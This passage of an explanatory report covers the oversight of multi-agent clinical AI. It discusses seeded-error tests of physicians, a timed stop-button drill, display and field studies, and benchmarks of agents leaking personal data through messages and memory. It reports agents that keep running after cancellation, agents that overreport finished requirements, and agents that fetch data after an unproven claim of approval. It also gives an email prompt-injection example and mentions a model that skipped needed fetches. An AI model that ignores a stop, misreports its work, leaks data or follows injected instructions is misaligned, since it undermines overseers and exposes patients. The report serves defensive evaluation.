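Spreading 40 errors over four combinations leaves ten for each. If a physician catches seven of ten, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 89%, which is too wide to be very useful, so the hospital would have to pool its physicians' results. Twelve physicians with 40 errors each would give 120 errors per combination and a margin of about eight percentage points, or somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to resemble one another. The pooled test can compare the four combinations, but it provides less information about any individual physician.

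A poor result alone does not show what needs fixing. Gaube and colleagues argue that error detection depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the overseer can identify it, and whether the available intervention works. If none of the twelve physicians catches the old weight, the screen is probably hiding it. If half of them catch it, training or workload is a more likely cause. If they all reject the dose but the patient's leaflet still lists the doubled dose, the software is at fault. After each rejection, testers should therefore also check the leaflet, the letter to the family doctor and the agents' memory.

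No seeded error may reach a patient. The safest method is to mix invented or closed cases into the physicians' normal list and give physicians extra time for them, so that real patients don't wait longer. If the hospital seeds errors in live cases, the software must hold the prescription until it has shown the physician the error, and a pharmacist who is not part of the test should watch each case. The false advice must stay out of the patient record, where a later search could retrieve it.

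Live cases are more realistic, but they produce results slowly. If the hospital seeds an error in one case in 50, a physician must handle 2,000 cases to meet 40 errors. A sensible compromise would be to measure hit rates in occasional sessions with many seeded errors, and to use rare errors in live cases to find out whether the department as a whole does much worse when errors are unusual. Managers should not punish individuals for their results in either test, because a physician who fears it can protect herself by rejecting more of the system's advice, right or wrong, which raises her false override rate and may harm patients.

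Langer and colleagues mention system updates and staff changes as possible occasions to repeat such a test, but how often to repeat it is still an open question. A new model may make different mistakes, and a new screen may hide a value that the old one displayed. The hospital could run a short version after every change to a model, a retrieval source or the display, and the full test if the short one gives a worse result than before. Each test would need new errors, because physicians may tell one another about the old ones.

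### A timed drill of the stop function

One of the sample checklist items reads roughly, "There is a stop button." In a multi-agent advisory system, the presence of a button is weak evidence that people can stop the work, because a program can acknowledge a cancellation and keep running. The hospital has to press the button and measure whether the work stops and how long that takes.

For the drill, testers open a case for an invented patient and let several tasks start, including the leaflet and the letter to the family doctor. They disconnect the outgoing mail. Then, without warning, they tell the physician on duty that the system is faulty. They record when she presses the button, when the screen confirms it, when the last task actually ends, and when she has worked out the dose from the guideline without the agents.

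In a test, the screen might show "stop requested" after two seconds, while the letter program sends its letter after 40 seconds and the last agent finishes after 95. The auditor could tick the checklist item even though the family doctor would have received the wrong dose. The hospital should set the time limit in advance, based on how soon the earliest harm could occur. If a letter can go out within 40 seconds, a stop that takes 95 seconds is too slow, even if the screen responds in two.

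How long physicians take to finish the case by hand also matters, since they may be out of practice. At least one drill should take place at night, when fewer colleagues are around to help. One should include a task that keeps running after it is cancelled, so that the testers can see whether the physician notices and knows whom to call.

### A better display that did not catch more errors

If physicians do badly in the test, the obvious remedy is a better interface. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tried this in three user studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. Participants checked the work of an agent that looks things up on websites. The agent ran in Magentic-UI, which shows the agent's plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visited.

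The first study used the existing display. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the correct figure. Participants found the record of the agent's steps long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer.

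Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then compared three shorter summaries. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's procedure looked reasonable. A physician could make the same mistake after reading that the agents had consulted the record, applied the guideline and had their opinions reviewed, because all of those steps took place in the case of the old weight.

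For the last study, the team combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full record and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people identified a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
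| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose by two correct judgements out of 48 with the new display, a gain that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not regard as meaningful. The averages they report imply that participants identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the hit rate did not change. The whole difference came from two correct answers that people rejected only with the old display. With the new display, people were quicker when they found an error, but noticeably more confident when they missed one.

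One likely reason is that the requirements came with green ticks. The team wrote the annotations by hand from the agent's account, so requirements the agent wrongly reported as met also got ticks. This is realistic, since software that summarises an agent's work would often have only that account to rely on. With so few participants, the effect on confidence could be anywhere from almost zero to very large. Participants could also repeat the task themselves in a browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays.

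The study is still a good reason to measure hits and false overrides directly. If the hospital introduced a similar screen and asked its physicians how they liked it, they might well report working faster and feeling more certain, even if as many wrong doses went through as before.

### Evidence from clinics in Kenya

The best field evidence on how clinicians respond to AI advice comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a single model rather than multiple agents. The model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. It reviews what the clinician types and returns comments with a color rating. Green means no concerns, yellow means moderate concerns, and red means a serious problem, shown in a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge. Unlike in the invented hospital, the clinician decides first and the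 software comments afterward, so an override here means keeping one's own decision despite a red alert.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Penda randomly chose about half of the clinicians to receive the AI tool. For the rest, the tool ran in "shadow mode", producing alerts that nobody saw, so the team could compare what clinicians did with and without them. To see whether clinicians acted on the alerts, Penda tracked the share of visits in which the final alert in any category was still red.

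At first, clinicians left 35–40% of visits in red whether or not they could see the alerts. This was partly because the software had become too slow for its comments to arrive in time, a problem that earlier testing had not revealed and that Penda's staff found by watching clinicians at work. An early design had also checked the plan only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to take them back. After Penda sped up the software, coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues, the share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who could not.

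The study's main outcome was the rate of clinical errors. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the AI tool. But patients in the two groups reported similar results. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the question. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

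The share of visits left in red has the same flaw as the override rate. Reviewers found a significant error in 68% of cases where a treatment stayed red, so clinicians apparently had good reason to ignore the alert in some of the others. The share would also fall if clinicians started obeying wrong alerts, and a ranking based on it encourages that. Errors fell too, so following the alerts evidently did more good than harm at Penda, but the share doesn't measure whether clinicians would reject bad advice.

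*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated an earlier version of the tool, addresses that question more directly. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115. Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the clinicians' final notes. The other 48 are weak evidence that clinicians caught the errors, because clinicians changed nothing in 62% of all the records and may have avoided some of the harmful advice simply by not acting on any advice.

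The later randomised trial used a newer version and looked mainly at patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

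The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians ignored only 232 alerts entirely, so in at least 484 of the 716 cases they had followed the advice to some extent. Testers who counted only ignored alerts would have missed about two thirds of the decisions the panel objected to. This is another reason for testers to record what a physician prescribes, not just whether she clicks "accept" or "reject".

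Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, in the tool's favour, but the 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08 is also consistent with no effect. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

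None of the three studies used seeded errors, and none can show how clinicians would respond to several agents that agree. The two that measured patients' outcomes show why a hospital cannot use those outcomes to judge its overrides. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* estimates that detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions could require more than 100,000 patients. A single hospital will not have that many people on blood thinners, but it can find out within weeks how many of 40 seeded wrong doses its physicians catch.

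Shadow mode would be useful in such a test because it shows which dose physicians choose when they have seen no advice, but it needs its own safeguard. During the 2025 study, a young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the group without visible alerts. The hidden tool had raised several red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs, and Korom and colleagues judged that the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them. Before the invented hospital runs its agents in shadow mode, it should decide which warnings are serious enough to show anyway, and who will receive them.

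## What agents may retrieve and tell one another

A physician can pass every override test and still not know that six agents have read a letter about her patient's 1998 psychiatric admission. The letter has no bearing on the dose the agents recommend, so it causes no error for her to catch. The hospital therefore has to protect personal data separately, by limiting what each agent may retrieve and what it may tell other agents.

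### One record and three readers

Suppose the hospital adds a scheduling agent, which books the patient's next blood test, and a billing agent, which charges her insurer. These two and the kidney agent all request her record. The hospital's idea of privacy determines how much of it each agent should get.

Secrecy means keeping information from anyone not authorized to see it. If all three agents run inside the hospital's own system and nobody breaks in, secrecy is no reason to refuse them any information.

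Under data minimisation, an organisation may use only the personal data that a stated purpose requires. The kidney agent needs the patient's age, weight, blood results and medicines. The scheduling agent needs her name, her phone number and the deadline for her test. The billing agent needs her insurance number and treatment codes, but none of the three agents needs the psychiatric letter.

Purpose limitation means that an organisation may not collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. If the billing agent searched treatment codes to find patients who might pay for the hospital's private weight clinic, it would break this rule even if it read only the data it needs for billing.

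Contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Whether it fits depends on the information's subject, sender, recipient and type, and on the terms under which it is passed on. Suppose the patient tells a nurse that she sometimes forgets her tablets. The kidney agent may learn this, but the billing agent should not tell her insurer. Data minimisation alone might not stop that disclosure, because the insurer could say it needs the information to check whether customers follow their treatment. The disclosure would still violate contextual integrity, because she told the nurse in confidence and for the sake of her care.

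The GDPR's rules on data minimisation and purpose limitation apply to medical treatment too. American law is looser. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, explain that the "minimum necessary" standard in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, exempts treatment, so it could restrain the billing agent but not the kidney agent. They therefore treat the requirement that each request be necessary as a stricter rule that a hospital may impose on its agents, not as a test of legality.

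The AEPD's guide, updated in February 2026, explains how organisations can use agents to process personal data lawfully, covering agents' weak points, legal duties, threats and possible countermeasures. The AEPD warns against both irrational rejection and uncritical acceptance of agents, and wants organisations to apply data minimisation to each operation, not only to the task as a whole. When an agent answers an e-mail, for example, the step that checks the grammar doesn't need the recipient's name. The guide also describes an agent that has to find out whether an employee is on a guest list, and could ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the whole list. In the hospital, the coordinator could ask whether the patient is 80 or older and receive "yes" instead of her date of birth.

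### Allowed sets and where they fail

Software can't limit agents to "only what is needed" until someone specifies what that is. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives three reasons why specifying it is harder for agents than for ordinary software. A request in everyday language doesn't state which data it requires, irrelevant material can contaminate a model's context, and developers may give agents too much access because they don't know in advance what a task will need.

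An allowed set is the hospital's answer for a particular task. It lists the fields that a given agent or channel may carry.

| Channel | Allowed | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Patient record to retrieval agent | Age, latest weight and its date, kidney results, current medicines | Psychiatric letter, address, insurance number |
| Coordinator to specialist agents | The same fields, under a case number | Name and patient number |
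| Coordinator to scheduling agent | Name, telephone number, type of test, latest date | Weight, dose, medicines |
| Coordinator to billing agent | Insurance number, treatment codes | Test results, specialists' opinions |
| Medication agent to web search | Names of medicines | Anything about the patient |

To compile the lists of allowed data for its benchmark, *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) had two experts in each domain rate whether a task required each piece of data. Only data that both experts considered at least probably necessary was allowed. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive data fields, of which three were allowed.

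A fixed list fails when a case is unusual. The 1998 letter might mention that the patient bled badly after an operation, which would matter a great deal to anyone prescribing a blood thinner. A rule that excludes psychiatric documents would hide this from every agent. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a logged way to override a refusal, since people tend to work around a block that has no exceptions. They also note that free-text notes don't separate neatly into clinical facts and identifying details. Software can label or strip such notes in advance, but it will sometimes remove too much or too little.

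The retrieval agent should also work under the access rights of the person who opened the case. Otherwise a receptionist could ask the agents about a record she isn't allowed to open. These rights set only an upper limit, though. The physician is allowed to open the whole record, including the letter, so her rights would not keep the letter out of the packet. Information the agents fetch for her could also reach another user of the same system, so the software has to check the recipient as well as the person asking.

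A program can check each request before it runs. Lee and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 review DeepSeek V4 Pro's requests for patients' identifying details. The reviewer was given the task, the policy and the reasoning behind the request, but not the data. It blocked all 1,356 unnecessary requests and wrongly blocked 0.6% of 3,832 necessary ones. When DeepSeek reviewed its own requests, it let through 0.9% of the unnecessary ones and blocked 1.3% of the necessary ones. These are best-case figures, because the reviewers received the same rule that the researchers had used to decide which requests were necessary. If a hospital knows the type of task in advance, it can use a fixed rule instead of a second model.

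Filtering messages reduces task completion more. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a filter that masked any field outside a channel's allowed set. In 120 scenarios, unneeded sharing inside the system fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task completion also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because the filter blocked data that some agents needed to share. In 50 other scenarios, banning agents from passing on any sensitive data reduced task success to between 35% and 65%.

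A filter that examines one message at a time can also miss leaks that involve several messages. Wu, Delattre and Cao (2026), in *Judging Before Propagation*, distinguish direct disclosure, where an agent receives something it should not have, from two less obvious failures. In cumulative disclosure, permitted facts together reveal a protected one. In transitive disclosure, an agent permitted to have a fact forwards it to one that is not. They tested several checks on 144 invented cases, each with four agents and 30 stored facts. An attacker controlled one or two of the agents.

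| When the check takes place | Unauthorised disclosures per case | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 15.84 | 81.0% |
| When a fact leaves memory | 10.47 | 83.3% |
| At every transfer | 6.11 | 80.7% |
| In advance, removing the fact before it reaches an agent that may not have it | 1.49 | 80.0% |
| In advance, withholding the fact if any later agent may not have it | 0.62 | 77.9% |

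Checking the whole route in advance worked best, and most of the extra benefit came from preventing transitive disclosure. But the designer must know the route, and the experiments kept it fixed during each task. The method also depends on a good judge. When Wu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with the older Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, only 62.2% of answers were correct under the strictest check, compared with 81.0% without any protection. The count of cumulative disclosures covers only pairs of facts that the researchers had marked beforehand as revealing, and a hospital would not have a complete list of such pairs.

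Some inferences can't be prevented without harming the patient. Suppose another patient takes lithium. The kidney agent needs this information because lithium can damage the kidneys. But doctors prescribe lithium mainly for bipolar disorder, so the agent could infer the likely diagnosis from the list of medicines even if the system withholds every psychiatric document. The inference may be wrong, since doctors sometimes use lithium for cluster headaches. The AEPD warns that agents can breach the data minimisation principle by inferring new categories of data about people, and the accuracy principle by inferring them wrongly. The hospital can keep the medicines from the scheduling and billing agents and forbid the kidney agent to write down a psychiatric diagnosis, but the kidney agent could still infer one from the data it is allowed to see.

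A web search sends data out as well as bringing it in. The AEPD regards a call to an internet service as a partial output of the system, one that the user may never see. If the medication agent searches for the patient's name together with her blood thinner, the search company learns both. In a smaller test of 100 scenarios per model, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that agents sent unneeded sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of cases. A hospital can block names in queries, restrict agents to approved sites, or keep an up-to-date local copy of the guidelines so that the agents don't need the web. Removing the name is not always enough, because an age, a rare disease and a small village may together identify somebody. An insurer's AI agent that searches for a claimant may also find outdated gossip, or facts about another person with the same name. The safest default is to forbid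 searches about named people and let a person approve exceptions.

### How often agents share more than they need

AgentLeak, from February 2026, measures how often agents exceed their allowed sets. It has 1,000 scenarios, split equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran them on five models, all since superseded: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large. Each model handled each scenario once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with one worker. Excluding 21 incomplete runs left 4,979 traces, or records of what the agents did.

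The researchers looked for leaks in three ways. They searched for unique markers, called canaries, that they had planted in the data, and they used pattern matching to find structured identifiers such as social security numbers. They then used a small language model to check whether passages conveyed a protected fact in other words. The model accounted for 82% of the detected leaks. On a separate set of labelled passages, it missed about 7% of leaks and wrongly flagged about 5% of clean passages. An expert reviewed 100 of the detected leaks and agreed with 94.

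| Where unneeded data appeared | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Final output of a single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output of two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Their shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of the three places, with two agents | 68.9% |

Adding a second agent reduced unneeded data in the final output but increased the share of cases in which such data appeared somewhere in the system. In 41.7% of traces, a message or the shared memory contained unneeded data but the output did not. That percentage is of all traces, including those without any leak, although the paper describes it as the share of violations that output checks miss. Since 68.9% of traces leaked somewhere, an audit of outputs alone would have missed about 60% of the leaking traces (41.7/68.9), and about 72% of those in healthcare.

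The exact rates depend a good deal on the set-up. In tests of four popular frameworks without any attack, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of cases. The attacks in half of the main test's scenarios can't explain its higher rates, although El Yagoubi and colleagues say they do, because messages in that test leaked in 69.3% of traces without an attack and in 66.3% of those with a strong one. *Loose Lips* (2026) makes the related criticism that benchmarks of this kind don't isolate how the model, the agent's role and the course of the dialogue affect violations. Still, all five models leaked more often through messages than through outputs. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which leaked least, did so in 28.1% of traces through messages and in 3.3% through outputs.

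### Can agents in one system leak to each other?

An engineer at the hospital could fairly object that most of these leaks reached no one. The coordinator and the kidney agent may be the same model running twice on the same computer with different instructions. If the coordinator already has the psychiatric letter, passing it to the kidney agent doesn't reveal it to another person. Doctors don't usually consider it a leak to give a colleague a patient's whole file.

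El Yagoubi and colleagues reply by distinguishing a breach of data minimisation from a greater risk of later exposure and from a breach of confidentiality. Their benchmark mainly measures the first, and they don't claim that every unneeded message breaches confidentiality. Data minimisation limits what an organisation does with data internally, so it can be breached even if no outsider sees the data. They argue that unneeded sharing may break the law by itself, but they leave open the legal status of messages between agents.

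Each message also creates another copy of the information in it, which may end up in a log that technicians read or in memory that the system uses for the next patient. An attacker who takes control of the kidney agent gets everything that the coordinator sent it.

The objection is right about the word "leak" and justifies reporting internal messages separately from disclosures to outsiders, but it doesn't make the messages harmless. If the hospital runs every agent on its own computers and deletes the messages when a case closes, sending an unneeded field is a minor fault. If an outside company runs the kidney agent, the same field goes to a third party. An auditor therefore needs to know who operates each agent and who can read its messages, which AgentLeak's percentages don't show.

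### Results from newer models

Some newer models fetch much less unnecessary identifying information. Lee and colleagues ran 374,000 trials with 100 synthetic patient records. Some tasks, such as adjusting diabetes medicine, required no names or identity numbers. Claude Opus 4.8 never fetched identifying details for these tasks. GPT-5.5 did so in 20.9% of trials when urged to gather everything, but in only 0.5% when its instructions contained no privacy policy and in none when they included one.

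Three other models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus, fetched such details unnecessarily in 10.5% to 24.4% of trials, excluding trials in which they were urged to gather everything. The rate was at most 1.3% with a plain request, but rose to between 43% and 76% when the user claimed, without evidence, that someone had approved all tool use. Under the strictest policy, between 48% and 93% of these unnecessary fetches did not show in the final answer. The extra data did not clearly make the answers more complete. Claude Opus 4.8, however, was too restrained when instructed to avoid identifying details unless strictly necessary, and skipped 15.4% of the fetches that other tasks required.

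Agents also have to decide what to share with colleagues. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) tested this in 265 workplace scenarios where several people share one system. In one task, agents decide whether a patient can leave hospital. They need to know whether she is stable, can walk and has help at home, but the people they consult also know other things about her. The table shows results for two models from autumn 2026, both instructed to protect privacy. An unneeded fact counts as leaked if it came out in any of three runs.

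| Arrangement | GPT-6 Astra: unneeded facts shared | GPT-6 Astra: needed facts gathered | Claude Fable 5.1: unneeded facts shared | Claude Fable 5.1: needed facts gathered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the data | 19.3% | 90.6% | 40.3% | 98.7% |
| Several agents and a coordinator | 15.6% | 78.4% | 18.1% | 82.9% |
| Several agents, no coordinator | 11.9% | 69.4% | 11.4% | 67.5% |

Splitting the data among agents protected privacy largely because the agents shared less of everything, including what the task required. Across eight models and all three arrangements, agents shared an unneeded fact, showed something to the wrong user or missed a needed fact in at least 79.6% of runs.

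The kind of information mattered more than its sensitivity. As a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol shared only 0.2% of personal facts that were clearly unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to a needed fact and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but weren't. A current model might well leave out the psychiatric letter but tell the scheduling agent that the patient is busy on Tuesday because she is seeing a psychiatrist. Gupta and colleagues also tested two tools that filter what a single agent gathers. Both reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's unneeded sharing from 24.8% to about 6%, but the proportion of needed facts that got through also fell, from 97% to between 75% and 78%.

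*Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents become more likely to treat sensitive details as shareable after they see other agents disclose information.

The objection about internal messages does not apply when the recipients are outsiders. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 office tasks involving e-mail, calendars and similar applications. The share of tasks in which protected data reached a forbidden outside recipient ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's software. The researchers kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, so these figures do not show how often agents leak in normal use. The comparisons between agents are more informative. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in different software, so a hospital has to test the whole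 system and not just the model.

Repeating each task five times raised the share of tasks with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points, so a single run without a leak proves little. Guo and colleagues also found that agents protected obvious identifiers better than everyday details. On average, agents leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. A hospital that tests its agents only with identity numbers will probably underestimate how much they leak.

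### The Rule of 2

The AEPD's guide also contains a quick check called the Rule of 2, which began in 2021 as advice on browser security. Under this rule, an agent may do no more than two of the following: process unvetted input, be able to access sensitive information, and act without human approval.

The AEPD illustrates the rule with an agent that answers e-mail automatically. Anyone can write to it, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a message. If the agent can open the user's files and send replies by itself, one message telling it to send back a confidential file may be enough to leak that file. The organisation can fix this by having a person approve every action, by accepting only input it can vouch for, or by cutting off the agent's access to sensitive data.

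In a multi-agent advisory system, the rule should apply to the group as well as to each agent. The hospital's retrieval agent reads letters from outside clinics and has access to patient records, but it cannot send anything. The program that writes to family doctors sends letters automatically but never reads outside post. Each passes the check alone, but text from an outside letter can travel through the coordinator to the letter program, so together they have all three properties: they read outside text, have access to patient records and send letters.

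The AEPD calls the Rule of 2 only a minimum because it deals with cybersecurity. Data protection law also requires that the data be accurate and up to date, that agents and third parties receive no more than they need, and that automated decisions respect further limits when they involve health data or children. If the hospital has the physician approve every prescription and letter, its system complies with the Rule of 2 even if the agents work from a weight recorded two years ago and all six have a copy of the psychiatric letter.

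## What the system may remember

Limits on retrieval and messages apply while the agents work on a case. When the case closes, the hospital must also decide what the agents keep, because a stored fact can resurface years later in an unrelated case or in front of a user who should not see it.

### Four kinds of memory

| Kind of memory | Whose data it holds | What it is for | When it should end |
|---|---|---|---|
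| Working memory within a case | The patient's, plus whatever the physician types | Finishing this case | When the case closes |
| Long-term memory of a person | The patient's or the physician's | Continuity between visits | On a set date, or as soon as the fact changes |
| Memory shared among agents | That of anyone an agent has written about | Sparing agents repeated work | With the case, unless an item has its own reason to stay |
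| Lessons from many cases | Past patients', unless someone has removed every trace of them | Better advice in later cases | When the lesson stops being true |

The system may also store information about the physician. Recording "prefers short answers" is harmless, but recording "usually rejects the kidney agent's advice" starts to build an employee profile. The AEPD recommends storing only the aspects of a user's behaviour that matter for the task.

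Shared memory needs particular care because every agent can read what any other agent stores there. AgentLeak found unneeded data in shared memory in 46.7% of two-agent runs.

A lesson such as "check the date of every weight" contains no personal data. But agents often learn from stored examples of earlier cases, and an example such as "woman of 82, psychiatric admission in 1998, old weight used by mistake" could identify the patient to anyone who knows her. The AEPD asks organisations to consider whether they need past customers' data in memory at all, and whether they may lawfully use it each time the agents handle another person's case.

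### A patient who returns after two years

Suppose a man of 61 came to the hypothetical hospital two years ago after several blackouts. His doctors diagnosed epilepsy and prescribed carbamazepine. The agents saved the diagnosis, the drug and his request for once-a-day tablets, which he made because he forgets evening doses. A heart specialist elsewhere has since found that an abnormal heart rhythm caused the blackouts, and the man has stopped taking carbamazepine. He now needs a blood thinner.

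Remembering the patient's preference about tablets helps. His preference hasn't changed, so nobody has to ask him again, and he is more likely to take a drug that suits his habits.

The other two memories are a problem. Carbamazepine can weaken some blood thinners, so the medication agent may rule out the most suitable one because of a drug he no longer takes. A program that drafts fitness-to-drive reports might reuse the diagnosis, although he disclosed his symptoms to get treatment. If every department's agents share the memory, a receptionist who asks why his appointment is so long may learn that he "has epilepsy".

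The hospital also has a patient record, which weakens the case for a separate memory. Agents that check the record each time will find the new diagnosis if the specialist's letter has arrived, and a nurse can enter the preference for once-a-day tablets there too. If the letter never arrived, the record is as outdated as the memory. Only asking the patient would then reveal the change, so some questions are worth repeating.

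Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, measured benefits and drawbacks of memory in one experiment. They created 300 simulated users from US census records, each with 24 attributes such as age, income and health insurance. Each user had 80 conversations with an assistant that could or could not consult summaries of earlier ones. The software wrote summaries in both versions, so the only difference was whether the assistant used them.

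With memory, conversations were shorter, and the answers were more helpful and more consistent with what the user had said before. But by the later sessions, memory also let a model that read all the summaries correctly infer more of the user's attributes, and the gap generally widened over time. The assistant brought up details from earlier sessions in 38.1% of its responses, often taking them for granted, and users confirmed them or added to them. Users often left wrong details uncorrected, and these then went into the next summary. The returning patient might similarly hear "given your epilepsy" and not correct it. Without memory, the assistant asked more open questions (in 14.2% of responses, against 10.7% with memory), and an open question would give him a natural chance to mention the new diagnosis.

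A language model simulated the users, but a pilot with eight people found effects in the same direction. When Kaneko and colleagues told two of the four assistants not to state or assume personal attributes unless the user raised them, the summaries revealed about as little personal information as they did without memory, and most of the gain in quality remained. The hospital could give its agents a similar instruction, with an exception for questions that check whether an old fact is still true.

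### What agents disclose from memory

*Loose Lips* (October 2026) found that agents with persistent memory disclosed personal information in ordinary conversations, with no attacker involved. Each agent had the memories of one invented person, an average of 147 facts about health, money, relationships and other matters. One agent opened each conversation to carry out a task, such as negotiating with a landlord, and a second agent played the other party. With ten invented people, nine possible partners for each and 49 tasks, there were 4,410 pairings.

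Seven models were tested in the first role and five in the second. All came from the openly available Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families. GPT-5 judged which facts were appropriate for each task, using contextual integrity as the standard, and a smaller model checked which facts the first agent had stated in full. The table gives averages for six-turn conversations.

| Model in the first role | Necessary facts shared | Unsuitable facts shared |
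|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 40.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.8% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 37.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.6% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 33.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.7% | 0.9% |

The percentages in the last column are small, but if 100 of a person's 147 facts are unsuitable for a task, 4% of them is four private facts in one conversation.

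The paper concludes that models which do more of the task also leak more, and that all seven models tested show this tradeoff. The table supports a weaker claim, since Llama 3.1 70B shared more necessary facts and fewer unsuitable ones than either version of Qwen3-8B. All seven models are also well behind current ones.

Longer conversations also affected models unevenly. Between one turn and six, leakage by Qwen3-4B with reasoning rose from about 1.6% to 4.9%. Qwen3-8B with reasoning hardly changed, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed below 1%. For most models, the leakage rate peaked in the first or second turn. The choice of partner made almost no difference.

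Instructions had some effect on how much private information agents leaked. When agents were told to consider whether each disclosure suited its context, leakage fell by about two percentage points for Qwen3-4B with reasoning but barely changed for the Llama models. The paper reports an average cut of about 61%, which is more than its results for individual models imply. Telling agents to complete the task no matter what raised leakage by 39% on average, even though the same instruction told them to share nothing private.

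Every agent in the study had a memory, so the results can't show how much of the leakage came from memory. But they suggest that a hospital shouldn't rely on telling an agent to keep a stored fact private. It is safer to keep the fact out of the memories of agents that don't need it.

### Separating memory by purpose

The AEPD describes two extremes. An organisation can put everything into one large store and let the agents decide what to use, or it can divide memory by purpose, then by case and by user. The AEPD recommends considering such divisions and lets the organisation decide how strict they should be, from physically separate stores to labels in a shared catalogue. Labels take less work, but one badly written query can return everything. For the hospital, separate stores for treatment, scheduling and billing, each with its own login, seem worth the extra work.

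Access then depends on each agent's role. The scheduling agent can open only the scheduling store, which contains appointments and no diagnoses. But the purpose "treatment" is broad enough to cover both the blood thinner and the 1998 psychiatric letter, so the treatment store also needs an allowed set for each task. The AEPD also wants users' memories kept apart from the organisation's. Otherwise, a physician's habit of prescribing one drug could influence the advice her colleagues get.

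The AEPD proposes that "in certain processing" the organisation or the user should be able to switch off persistent memory, perhaps only for risky subtasks. It distinguishes this from telling a model to ignore what it has stored. Navaie's *From Rights to Runtime*, an opinion piece for developers, goes further. It proposes keeping memory across tasks off until the user turns it on, and labelling every item with its purpose and an expiry date, such as 30 days for planning a trip. In a hospital, though, the user is the physician and the person remembered is usually the patient, so the physician's decision to turn memory on can't replace the patient's own choice. It would be simpler for the hospital to leave long-term memory of patients off and use the medical record.

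Expiry dates work well for appointments but badly for medical facts. A record of an allergy should not be deleted after 30 days, and a diagnosis can be out of date the next day. If the hospital keeps such facts in memory, it could give each one a date after which agents may use it only to ask a question, such as "Are you still taking carbamazepine?"

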